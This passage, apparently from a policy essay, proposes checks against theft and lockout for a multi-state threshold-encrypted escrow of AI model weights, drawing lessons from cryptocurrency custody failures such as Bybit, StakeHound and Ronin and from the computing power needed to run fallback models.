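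| Each delegation uses its own tools to identify what it is approving and which machine will receive it | Bybit's falsified web page |
| Changing the holders or the threshold takes notice and a waiting period | Drift's immediate change of administrator |
| Delegations investigate a failed round before repeating it | THORChain's spoiled signing rounds |
| The count includes every machine that holds readable keys or weights | Harmony's servers |

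Governments may have good reasons not to tell one another who makes their secure equipment or where they keep it. The other members then cannot rule out a shared supplier, so it is cautious to assume that one company made all the undisclosed equipment. If three of the seven states refuse to disclose these details, a single failure affecting all their equipment may be enough to lock the escrow.

The last check is likely to be the hardest to pass, because even if states divide the key among seven vaults, they still have to trust the one data centre that runs the model.

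### Checks for lockout

The corresponding checks for lockout test whether the states could still use the model after ordinary accidents and disagreements.

| Check | Case behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly five holders decrypt a test file before the developer deposits the weights, and different groups repeat the test until all seven shares have worked | StakeHound's ether, deposited before a drill exposed the faulty backup |
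| No supplier, alliance or storage site accounts for three shares | Fireblocks, which StakeHound says held two of four shares when two losses were enough for lockout |
| One holder's mistake cannot block decryption | The cryptographers' election |
| Each state has a tested spare on a different type of device | Basel's three USB sticks |
| Members confirm every year that each share still exists, and replace missing ones | Prime Trust's steel plates |
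| Every member keeps its own copy of the decryption software | Parity's deleted library |
| The encrypted file is the promised model | Ronin's players, who held claims on an empty pool for six days |

The drills are safer with threshold decryption than with Shamir's original method, which would rebuild the key in every drill and give an attacker a chance to steal it.

Checking the deposited file is riskier, because the surest way is to decrypt the weights and run them, which briefly leaves the whole model in readable form. States could do this on a few isolated machines under joint supervision, compare the model's answers with those of the developer's service, and then destroy the machines' storage. Without such a test, a developer could deposit an old or damaged model and nobody would know until the escrow was needed. To limit the exposure, states might reasonably test only major new versions.

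Members also need computers that can run the model, a requirement that did not arise in the cryptocurrency cases. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together for Kimi K3, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They advise states to store fallback models locally, keep enough computing power to run them, and regularly test switching to them. A state in an escrow should do the same, because five approvals will not help it if the only data centre that can run the model belongs to the government that cut it off.
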